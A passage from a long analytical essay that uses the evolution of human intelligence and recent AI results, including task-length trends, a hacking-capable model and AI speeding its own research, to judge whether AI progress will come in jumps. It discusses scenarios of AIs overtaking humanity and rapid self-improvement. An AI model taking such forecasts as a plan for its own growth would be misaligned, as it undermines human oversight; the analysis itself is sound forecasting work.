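The skill can survive only if the accuracy, *p*, multiplied by the number of teachers, *n*, is greater than 1. With two teachers, the skill dies out when *p* is 0.5, but 56 per cent of people have it when *p* is 0.6, and 82 per cent when *p* is 0.7. With ten teachers, a *p* of 0.23 is enough for 90 per cent of people to have the skill.

Enquist and colleagues think a copying accuracy of 0.9 is rare even among humans, so the human advantage may come as much from having many teachers as from copying each one well. They also find that skills last much longer in larger populations, which fits Henrich's account of the lost boats.

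The hardest part of cumulative culture may be getting it started. In the simulations in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, large brains and social learning evolved under many conditions if individuals already learned from each other and copied with more than 85 per cent accuracy. If most individuals began by learning alone, the accuracy had to be close to 100 per cent. A species could therefore go without cumulative culture for a very long time, even if it would benefit enormously from it. This supports one explanation Ngo considered for why other animals lack cumulative culture.

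The human leap could have come from culture and still have begun with a small change in brains. *Darwin's Unfinished Symphony*, Hanson's post about a book by Laland, says that humans copy so reliably partly because they are smart. But people don't need to understand everything they copy. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* describes experiments in which each participant improved on what earlier ones had made, such as paper aeroplanes or baskets. In some of these experiments, nobody correctly understood why the results got better.

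AI developers can copy a trained model perfectly, so AI doesn't have to cross this threshold the way human ancestors did. A smooth improvement in AI's ability to learn from others would cause a similar leap only if AI were losing knowledge in some other way.

### Can the leap happen twice?

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding argues that the leap from chimpanzees to modern humans can't happen again. Humans went from no symbolic language to a great deal of it, and from no cumulative technology to modern industry, which he calls "zero-to-one" differences. For example, physicists can already predict the movements of the planets very accurately, so a better mind could improve on those predictions only slightly. Most of the change also happened long after modern humans appeared, through the growth of culture. Vinding concludes that people who credit the change to individual brains will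 overestimate what a better AI could achieve by itself.

Vinding is right that nobody can invent language or science for the first time again, but that doesn't rule out other zero-to-one changes. Writing let people store knowledge outside their brains for the first time, and computers first let them do some of their thinking outside their brains. Minds that could copy themselves would be another such change.

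Vinding also uses chess to question the idea that all humans fall within a narrow part of the intelligence scale. A novice is rated about 800, and the highest rating any human has reached is 2,882. Computers took more than 40 years to go from beating novices to beating the world champion, and by the end they had about a million times more computing power. He cites estimates that a perfect player would be rated around 3,600, only about 700 points above the best human.

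This is good evidence that the human range can be wide, at least in chess. But by his own figure, a player 700 points behind would win only about 1.5 per cent of the time, so a gap that looks small on the scale can mean almost certain defeat. Chess also has fixed rules and a best possible result, so it may leave less room for improvement than science or business.

AI's dependence on human culture partly supports Vinding's view. One commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* imagines someone in 1950 with the computers and code to train a modern language model, and doubts the model could have done much, because there was no internet for it to learn from. If so, much of what AI can do comes from what people have written, and going beyond that may be harder for AI than catching up was. Another commenter thinks AI could build its own culture faster than humans could, but isn't sure how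 much faster.

In 2013, Yudkowsky considered the one-time gain through arguments and replies. One argument is that the Moon landings might owe little to the power of a single human brain, because there are many more humans than chimpanzees and they communicate much better. The reply is that chimpanzees probably wouldn't understand linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, even if they had a million years and could transfer skills directly from brain to brain.

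A critic could answer that speech and writing greatly changed how knowledge accumulates, and that a species can make that change only once. But people still share knowledge much less well than AIs might. Humans can't transfer a complete skill to someone else or make a thousand copies of Einstein. Yudkowsky suggests that humans might be only 1 per cent of the way through this change, rather than 99 per cent.

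He then considers whether the first 1 per cent could be worth more than the rest. This is possible in a simple model where each mind produces one unit of thinking and can also use some share of what all the others produce.

| Number of minds | Share of others' thinking each can use | Thinking available to each mind |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | None | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 11 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
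| 100 million | 1% | 1 million |
| 100 million | 100% | 100 million |

For 100 million minds, going from sharing nothing to sharing 1 per cent of what they know multiplies the knowledge available to each by a million, while going from 1 per cent to complete sharing multiplies it by only another 100. A thousand minds that share everything have far less knowledge available than 100 million that share 1 per cent. On these assumptions, a small group of AIs could be much better than humans at sharing knowledge and still be unable to compete with humanity.

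But a further factor of 100 would still be a huge advantage. The thousand minds fall behind only because there are so few of them. In this model, a million AIs that shared everything would match the 100 million people, and a company with enough computers could add copies much faster than a human population can grow. So the argument casts more doubt on one AI overtaking humanity alone than on a very large number of them doing so.

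Yudkowsky doubts that humans have already crossed all the important thresholds. The printing press seemed to bring larger gains than speech or writing had, which would be odd if only the first step mattered. He also lists things people can't do, such as rewriting their own source code, expanding onto new hardware or thinking through very long chains of reasoning without error. These are good reasons to think AI could have advantages that no human has, but we can't infer from them how large the gains would be. Yudkowsky admits that the history of growth can hardly settle the question.

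### Are there ideas that people could never understand?

The physicist David Deutsch gives a different reason to think that AI can't repeat the human leap. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. He draws on the idea that a universal computer can run any program that another computer can, given enough time and memory. If human minds are universal in a similar way, an AI might think faster and remember more, but it could never have an idea completely beyond human understanding.

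Yudkowsky discusses a fictional version of this idea, from Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*. He objects that many people have tried and failed to understand linear algebra, and that some probably can't. If such a person were immortal, never got bored and had endless paper, they could simulate John von Neumann's brain by hand. The simulated von Neumann would understand linear algebra without the person understanding it. Yudkowsky thinks an immortal mouse could be universal in this limited sense too.

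A defender of Deutsch could reply that these people only lacked time, interest or good teaching. That is hard to disprove, because nobody has unlimited time to learn. But even if people could eventually understand everything an AI did, they might not understand it soon enough to respond. If a proof had a billion steps, someone who checked one step every second without sleeping would need nearly 32 years, while a computer that checked a million steps a second would finish in 17 minutes.

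Deutsch's view also allows for a sudden jump on the way to human-level AI. If a mind is either universal or not, there may be no halfway stage. An AI could improve steadily at many separate tasks and then suddenly become able to learn anything a person can.

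## What one evolutionary history can show about engineering

Even if everyone agreed on how much of the human leap came from brains and how much from culture, they would have explained only what happened to one group of apes under natural selection. People design AI, so applying the lesson to engineering requires a rule that relates how hard a problem is for selection to how hard it is for people. Yudkowsky proposed in 2013 that engineers should not struggle with anything that came easily to selection, because they can look ahead and selection can't.

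### Wheels, cake and icing

His example is the wheel. Freely turning wheels are efficient but have evolved only a handful of times. ATP synthase, a molecule that cells use to make their fuel, contains one. An animal with half a wheel would gain nothing from it, so no series of useful steps leads to a whole one, whereas an engineer can picture the finished wheel and build it.

Yudkowsky writes that if engineers took 80 years to build an AI as capable as *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished to see them need another 90 to reach the level of *Homo sapiens*. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first brains to *Homo erectus*, but only 1.8 million to get from there to us. If engineering time were proportional to evolutionary time, and the first stretch of evolution took 600 million years, engineers would finish the second stretch in about three months.

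Yudkowsky doesn't go that far, because he accepts that difficulty for engineers and difficulty for natural selection may follow different curves. Engineers might find everything up to *Homo erectus* vastly easier than selection did, and the last stretch only slightly easier. He thinks this is unlikely because nothing we have observed suggests it. A team that had built a *Homo erectus* would already have built a cerebral cortex, a limbic system and the ability to recognise objects. He calls human intelligence "the icing on top of the cake" of chimpanzee intelligence, so it would be strange for the team to get that far and then fail at the small step that remained.

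In a footnote, he explains how he could keep his view even if the two stretches took equally long. If a visitor from the future told him that they had, he would guess that engineers had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* "without building anything remotely like an actual Homo erectus", by methods that did not carry over to what *Homo sapiens* can do. Chess programs had already used such methods to beat people in a single field.

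The rule also has a weakness that the wheel example doesn't show. Selection lacked foresight, but it had an enormous number of trials. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimated that repeating a billion years of brain evolution in one year, with about 10^25 neurons alive at any time, would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of the day could perform 10^16. If computers improved tenfold every 6.7 years, as they assumed, closing the gap would take between 100 and 190 years. They thought a well-designed search could greatly reduce the computation needed, but they could not tell whether the reduction would be a factor of 10^5 or 10^25. So a few thousand researchers, however clever, might not quickly solve a problem that evolution solved with a whole planet of animals.

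### Theorems before chairs

AI has not gained its abilities in the order that animals did. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that mathematicians had tried to prove since the late 1970s. As Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the result concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers by adding and multiplying. The number of operations needed for one, the determinant, grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size. The proofs show that no fixed power limits the number needed for the other, the permanent. In the same week, three computer scientists published a faster way to find the cheapest network that links a set of points, a problem that had been open for decades, and credited the main ideas to an OpenAI model.

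That autumn, robots still had trouble with everyday physical tasks. *HUMANO* (2026), a benchmark for humanlike robots, found that sitting on a chair and picking a bottle off the ground were particularly difficult, and it included several other tasks that no system could do. In the simulated tests of *X2Real* (2026), robots often failed almost every time at plugging in a charger or driving a screw, though they completed part of the task. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) reports that no system succeeded more than 30 per cent of the time on any task. Success fell below 20 per cent when the object the robot needed was hidden or covered, and to zero when it was inside something else, though that last situation may have been too unlike the robots' training.

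Some robots do much better. DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, reports that a machine from the French company Gobano folded towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours. The company says the machine succeeded 99.5 per cent of the time, at 68 per cent of a human worker's pace. Tao (2026), in *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium*, describes the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August, where robots had to tidy a living room, fold clothes and hang out laundry, and interrupt their work to take in a parcel. According to a promotional account by 张 (2026), *全自主参赛拿下三项金牌，具身智能从赛场测试迈向真实场景应用*, the winner worked without human control and got close to full marks.

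Most teams at the games steered their robots by remote control, even though this halved their scores. A team that wanted the highest score would do this only if it expected its robot to earn less than half as many points by itself as with a person steering. A person can evidently get far more out of the same body, so for most of these robots the body was not the main problem. *RoboDojo* (2026) makes a similar comparison by having people with over 1,500 hours of practice steer the robots through the same tasks. Demonstration videos are a much worse guide because a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, as Newman (2026) points out in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*.

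Knowledge from text doesn't always help a model control a body. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's models in six everyday situations. When the models only had to write what they would do, they nearly always behaved safely. When they controlled a simulated robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one small model brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers chose situations likely to cause failures, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary use. They also note that one of OpenAI's general models has beaten specialised robot models at handling objects, so the gap between what general models know and what they can do with a body could close quickly. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces a test of how well general models learn such tasks from five practice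 attempts.

A chimpanzee can sit down and find food under leaves but can't do mathematics. AI has developed in nearly the opposite order, so it never had a chimpanzee-level stage. In Yudkowsky's terms, the engineers made much of the icing before they had the cake. His footnote therefore applies instead of his argument about 80 and 90 years, and nobody can reason that AI must be close to our level because it has reached an ape's. In 2013 he could still place AI on a scale from rock through bacterium, spider, lizard, mouse and chimpanzee to human, and he saw it moving up slowly and steadily, but by 2026 it was on several parts of the scale at once.

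The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed this pattern in the 1980s and thought evolution explained it. Selection has refined movement and perception for hundreds of millions of years, and abstract thought for hardly any time, so the older skills should be harder to reproduce. If he was right, the time a skill has spent evolving does predict how hard it is to engineer, and Yudkowsky was right to expect little difficulty in engineering the most recent skills.

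But sight is as old as grasping, and AI systems could recognise objects in photographs years before they could do research mathematics. The supply of training data fits the order in which AI gained these abilities better than evolutionary age does. The internet holds billions of photographs and pages of text, but few records of what a hand feels as it turns a screw. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* suggests a similar cause for its results. Robots with different designs failed in the same ways, and all had trained on the same collection of recordings, in which difficult situations were rare.

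This uneven progress does not rule out a jump, because AI could still lack one thing that every animal has. An AI also does not need hands to design a better AI, so clumsy robots would slow economic growth much more than they would slow an intelligence explosion inside a data centre, at least until the AI needed new chips.

### How engineering differs from selection

The two processes differ in several ways, and each difference affects how fast and how smoothly AI should improve.

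| Difference | Natural selection | AI engineering | Likely effect on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Each stage must be useful at once | Engineers can plan a whole design | Faster, and either smoother or more abrupt |
| Copying | A useful gene takes hundreds of generations to spread | Developers can copy a whole trained model | Faster, with more sudden effects |
| Borrowing | Genes almost never pass between distant species | Ideas pass between companies | Faster overall, but harder for one company to pull away |
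| Targets | Most selection is for other traits | Developers aim at ability | Faster and smoother |

Engineers' foresight could make AI progress either smoother or more sudden than evolution. Yudkowsky expects selection to get stuck in places where an engineer could plan a way forward, which would make AI progress smoother. But an engineer can also go straight to a design that has no useful halfway version, such as the wheel, and so make a jump that selection would not. Shulman and Bostrom describe a related trap. If the first nervous systems to evolve could never have supported much intelligence, the animals that had them might have filled every available niche and kept better designs from getting started. Engineers can reach dead ends too, but they can more easily go back and try something else.

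Yudkowsky explains borrowing by comparing China's economy, which was growing at about 8 per cent a year, with Australia's, which was growing at about 3 per cent. China grew faster because it could cheaply import knowledge others had already produced. Chimpanzees could not catch up with hominins this way. In 2013 he thought AI projects were too different from each other to trade much, though he admitted that chess programmers had made faster progress once they shared their code. Most leading AI models are now large neural networks of broadly similar design, which should make borrowing easier than he expected.

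Christiano relies on the difference in targets, and Shulman and Bostrom give examples of how much selection acts on things other than intelligence. Immune systems and parasites keep evolving against each other, and the same lethal mutations keep appearing. Where animals die young, the ability to learn has little time to make up for the energy it uses. An engineer evolving intelligence on a computer could avoid most of this.

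All four differences suggest that AI should improve faster than brains did. Whether it will improve in jumps is less clear, because copying makes sudden effects more likely while deliberate targets make them less likely.

### Luck that no observer could notice

The argument so far depends on intelligence having been easy for natural selection to produce. Shulman and Bostrom compare the possibility that most planets with life eventually produce something as intelligent as humans with the possibility that only one in 10^1000 does. In either case, every species that asks how intelligence evolved will find that it evolved in its own ancestors. The claim about returns requires that improvement stay easy near the human level, and the quick step from ape to human doesn't show this if the human line was extraordinarily lucky.

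Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Suppose God tosses a coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from all the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred is if it landed tails, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails. If you add the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for a larger population. That makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you look at the room number, so the two factors cancel and heads and tails are equally likely.

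The self-indication assumption makes it almost certain that intelligence evolves easily, because there would be far more observers like us if it did. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this would hold even if all the other evidence favoured the opposite view by a trillion trillion to one. Anyone who finds that too strong has to look for clues in the history of life, and the most useful clue is the timing of evolutionary events.

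### Five locks in an hour

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the time intelligence took to appear on Earth suggests its evolution was lucky. It took about four billion years, and recent estimates put the total time Earth can support life at about 5.5 billion. The pace of evolution has no obvious connection to the ageing of the Sun, so it would be a coincidence if intelligence typically took about as long to evolve as a planet stays habitable. If it typically took much less time, a species like ours would probably have appeared much earlier. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet can support life.

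The delay could come from a few hard steps, each so improbable that its expected waiting time is longer than a planet stays habitable. Hanson worked out how such steps would be spaced in a history where all of them happened. Suppose many people each have an hour to open five locks by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. If one lock normally takes ten hours on average and another takes a hundred, the people who succeed will still have spent about the same time on each, on average, because neither could have taken more than the hour. Hard steps should likewise fall fairly evenly across a planet's history, however hard each one was.

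The chance of completing *n* hard steps in time *t* grows roughly with t^n, so the time at which humans appeared limits how many there can have been. If Earth stays habitable for another 1.1 billion years, humans appeared about 80 per cent of the way through its habitable period. With seven hard steps, only 0.8^7, or 21 per cent, of the planets that produced intelligence would have produced it so early. With hundreds, such an early appearance would be practically impossible, so luck can't have sped up evolution at every stage.

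The same reasoning applies to the last stretch. Suppose Earth completed five hard steps in 5 billion years. Six million years, roughly the time since the split from chimpanzees, is 0.12 per cent of that. The chance that a given gap between steps is shorter than this is:

1 − (1 − 0.0012)^5 ≈ 0.006

That is 0.6 per cent. Yudkowsky likewise concludes that the time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* is too short for a plausible hard step, and that the path from ape to human was "smooth sailing" for selection.

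However, the calculation starts the clock at the split from chimpanzees. The wait for a hard step begins when the previous one ends, and it includes all the animals that might have taken the next step and never did. The result depends heavily on when that was:

| Where the wait began | Length of the wait | Chance of a gap this short |
|---|---|---|
| Split from chimpanzees | 6 million years | 0.6% |
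| Mouse-like ancestors | 50 million years | 5% |
| Early nervous systems | 600 million years | 47% |

If the wait began with the first nervous systems, a hard step in the last six million years would be unremarkable. If the final hard step was what enabled people to ask these questions, it would have to be recent. Shulman and Bostrom therefore infer only that at most one hard step occurred in those six million years, which is weaker than Yudkowsky's conclusion. A single hard step would be enough to make the human leap both sudden and lucky.

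### Crows and octopuses

Other clever animals help show which stretches of the evolution of intelligence were hard. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses still evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. The selection effect can't explain these cases, because humans could have existed without clever octopuses or crows. If separate lineages got this far, evolving a crow's mind from a simple nervous system probably didn't take extraordinary luck.

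Shulman and Bostrom caution that a crow's brain might work in a way that could never grow into human intelligence, much as a chess program can't grow into a scientist. They add that the lineages could share an earlier piece of luck. Eyes, for example, have evolved many times, but all of them use proteins and genes already present in a common ancestor.

Only humans have reached human-level intelligence, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first species to do so may prevent others from following, and humans have already caused many extinctions. Still, if crows, octopuses, elephants and apes all reached a broadly similar level and only one lineage went much further, the next step could have started from many lineages. That pattern would fit a hard step that took a long time to occur, but it would fit Christiano's view equally well, since selection may rarely have rewarded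 further gains in intelligence.

Yudkowsky doubts that even a hard step would hold engineers back for good. Complex cells and many-celled animals each took about a billion years to evolve, but engineers have had no comparable trouble building complicated things out of complicated parts. He goes further and argues that because selection is so crude, a problem can't be very hard if selection solved it at all, even after 10^100 tries. This doesn't follow. If a safe opens only with a very long random password, a clever person may be no better at finding it than a machine guessing at random.

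He says that if AI faced a hard step, many different systems would all get stuck at the same point, somewhere below the level of a mouse. The robots in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* look a little like this, because they fail in similar ways at finding hidden objects, while a mouse finds hidden food every day. But their shared training data is a simpler explanation, and the robot that won the household contest in Beijing suggests that the obstacle is not permanent.

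### Perhaps no step was hard

The long waits may not have involved much luck. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that for much of Earth's history the surface was unfit for humans and for earlier stages such as complex cells and many-celled animals. Each evolved fairly quickly once the environment changed to make it possible. On this view humans arrived "on time", neither early nor late. When the paper appeared in *Science Advances* in 2025, Mills said that hard steps "may not actually exist", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Intelligent life may be more likely to exist on other planets*.

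Astronomers may eventually be able to test whether evolution has hard steps. Centauri Dreams explains that if there are none, other planets should have the full range of atmospheres that Earth has had since its early history. If life usually gets stuck at a hard step, the later kinds of atmosphere should be rare or missing.

If Mills and colleagues are right, there is less reason to worry that luck made the evolution of intelligence look easier than it was, but time is also a worse measure of difficulty. Yudkowsky compares the long time evolution took to produce *Homo erectus* with the short time it then took to produce *Homo sapiens*. If evolution was held up for part of the longer period until the planet changed, that part is not evidence of how hard it is to design a mind. Their examples mostly concern stages before there were brains, so their proposal weakens a comparison that covers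 all four billion years of life much more than one that begins with the first nervous systems.

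## Whether AI progress has moved in jumps

Among those who argued from evolution, Yudkowsky expected abrupt advances in AI, Christiano expected steady improvement, and Soares thought one team's system might suddenly master fields that nobody had trained it in. Enough has happened since then to check some of these expectations.

After their 2021 debate, Christiano and Yudkowsky found one event on which their forecasts differed: whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at 16 per cent or more. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. If the medal was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view, someone who had found the two men equally credible should have moved to 67 per cent for Yudkowsky. But a fast, smooth trend could also have produced the medal, so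 the result is stronger evidence that Christiano underestimated the pace of progress than that progress came in a jump.

### Jumps in older technologies

Christiano's main evidence for gradual progress was the history of other technologies. AI Impacts has searched that history for discontinuities, which it measures in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if the record speed for crossing the Atlantic has been rising by half a knot a year and a new ship beats the record by five knots, that is a ten-year jump. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and a jump of more than 100 years "large".

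AI Impacts lists six jumps in the speed at which a military payload could cross the Atlantic, each equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. A converted bomber that flew across in 1919 at 106 knots was a jump of 351 years, and the first intercontinental missile, at about 10,000 knots, was a jump of roughly 500. Yet Columbus's second voyage, at 5.8 knots, was a jump of 1,465 years. On a straight-line trend, the earlier record can't have been rising by more than about 0.004 knots a year, so even a slow ship was centuries ahead of the trend. The size of a jump therefore depends as much on the earlier rate of progress as on the size of the advance.

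AI Impacts studied 38 trends and found a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate in 20 of them, and to at least a century in 15. Most of the 63 events behind these jumps were not clear-cut. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) counts ten that clearly broke from the earlier trend by more than a century and five that clearly did so by ten to a hundred years.

These figures don't measure how often technologies jump, because AI Impacts was looking for jumps and offered rewards to people who suggested them. A random sample of technologies would presumably contain fewer. The survey shows that nuclear weapons were not the only exception to gradual progress, but that clear cases are hard to find even when people look for them.

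*Continuing the takeoffs debate* raises an objection to using the history of bridges and ships at all. Since an optimiser does most of the designing in AI, developers might change something small and get a large improvement they didn't foresee, which is much less likely with a bridge. This is a good reason to give that history less weight than the record of AI itself, but it doesn't show that AI progress will jump. Optimisers can also make progress more regular, as OpenAI found when it predicted some of GPT-4's performance from much smaller models.

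### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

In 2022 that record seemed to contain many jumps. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic such as three-digit addition, but a version with 13 billion parameters did much better.

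Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a problem has ten steps and the model gets credit only if all of them are right. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, it solves the problem with probability p^10:

| Accuracy at each step | Chance of solving the problem |
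|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

If a task requires ten correct steps, raising the accuracy of each step from 0.80 to 0.95 lifts the success rate from 11 to 60 per cent. With partial credit for each correct step, the same improvement would look gradual. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests involved two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

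Later work suggested that scoring was not the whole explanation. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared language models by their loss in predicting text. On some tasks the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. So some thresholds in ability seem to be real, although they are in single skills and not in general intelligence.

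All-or-nothing scoring can also be the right choice, because someone who needs a ten-step calculation gets little use from a model that usually makes two mistakes in it. A model's usefulness can therefore jump while its accuracy rises smoothly. We also need to distinguish ability from its effects in the human case.

### The length of task AI can complete

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, captures reliability over many steps with a measure called the 50 per cent time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security, and a program can check the results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed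 at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A simple model shows why steady improvement could make this horizon grow exponentially. If an AI makes a fatal error at each step with a small probability *e*, the number of steps it has an even chance of finishing is about:

0.69 ÷ e

With an error rate of 1 per cent, an AI can manage 69 steps, and with 0.5 per cent, 138. Each halving of the error rate doubles the horizon. But this assumes that the AI never repairs its mistakes. An AI that could reliably notice and fix them might finish tasks of almost any length, so a gradual improvement in self-correction could produce a sudden rise in the horizon.

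So far the horizon has grown quickly without a leap of that kind. METR (2026) estimated that it had doubled every 196.5 days overall (about 3.6-fold growth a year), but every 130.8 days since 2023 (about 6.9-fold). Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that developers had by then completed several training runs much larger than GPT-4's, and that progress had not included "any very large jumps". This counts against Soares's picture, in which a system gains wide abilities all at once, but only for the model sizes developers have tried.

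The steeper trend may partly reflect the time-horizon scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs and found that 30-minute tasks, as timed on people, were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models were in the easy range in 2023 and 2024, so they would have seemed to speed up even at a constant rate of improvement. But their progress should have slowed after they left that range, and in Greenblatt's figures it sped up, with the doubling time falling from about 185 days in 2024 to 135 days in 2025.

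The human completion times are also uncertain, because some tasks had few or no successful human attempts. This affects the estimated time horizons more than their growth rate. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for it in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of more than two.

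*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. The models did worse when they had to use judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful.

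Work inside companies is also harder than the tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of the METR trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use their own models. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated task length was 33 times what OpenAI measured and 41 times what Google measured. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation. Results on tasks that a program can mark may therefore overstate both what AI can do on other tasks and how quickly it is improving.

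### Seven months ahead of trend

The clearest recent candidate for a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and initially gave only to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests, most of them about exploiting known software flaws, into one index. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

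Seven months of progress is far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity, but that standard is very demanding in a field that moves this fast. If an ability doubles every four months, seven months of progress multiplies it by 3.4, and ten years multiplies it by about a billion. An advance could therefore alarm everyone who used the AI and still not count as a discontinuity.

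Mythos Preview also shows how a jump in effects can differ from a jump in ability. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered partner organisations up to $100 million of free use, and Epoch AI could not tell how much of the rise came from better models and how much from more searching. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily tested piece of software, tried the model, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

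Britain's AI Security Institute tested AI models on complete attacks on simulated networks, which require a long chain of steps. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview completed one of the simulations in three out of ten attempts, while no other model had completed it. The ten-step example predicts this kind of result even without a sudden change in the accuracy of each step.

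In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz thought the model was on trend, given its size and the time since earlier models, but that it had crossed a threshold at which AI's hacking abilities became frightening. If he is right, a fast but unsurprising improvement caused a sudden change in danger. That supports the weaker reading of the human case, in which smooth changes can have sudden effects.

### Has progress become faster?

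Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI ability had clearly accelerated, and the change seemed to coincide with the release of reasoning models in 2024. Rewarding models for correct answers works best in fields such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI therefore warns that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

*METR Time Horizons*, an online essay, explains why such an acceleration might be temporary. Developers could increase spending on this kind of training very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but not once it became a large part. The essay predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. If this is right, the steeper trend comes from using up easy gains, which is also how some people interpret the human leap.

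The newest evidence does not yet show the slowdown. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and published the results in November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding 19 months, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

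People disagree about whether this is a steeper slope or a single step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show one step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found a good fit with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep. With so few models, it is hard to choose between these accounts, but in both, progress became faster after the step, so a single jump is not enough to explain the data.

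No company has pulled far ahead of its rivals either. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported scores on Epoch AI's index of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra led in mathematics and Fable in software. This fits Hanson's expectation that ideas would spread between developers, though the scores cover only released models.

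### AI that improves AI

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration at Anthropic, but called this judgement very uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. If it is roughly right, it matters more than any jump in the past trend, because AI could speed up its own development however human intelligence evolved. Pope allowed for this route to a fast takeoff even though he rejected the evolutionary analogy.

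Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much faster researchers would have to work for the overall pace of AI progress to double. Progress comes partly from larger computers, which AI was not speeding up, so better methods would have to arrive two to three times as fast. Finding methods takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises only with the square root of the researchers' speed, so they would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raised this to about ten times to allow for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times. She warned that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

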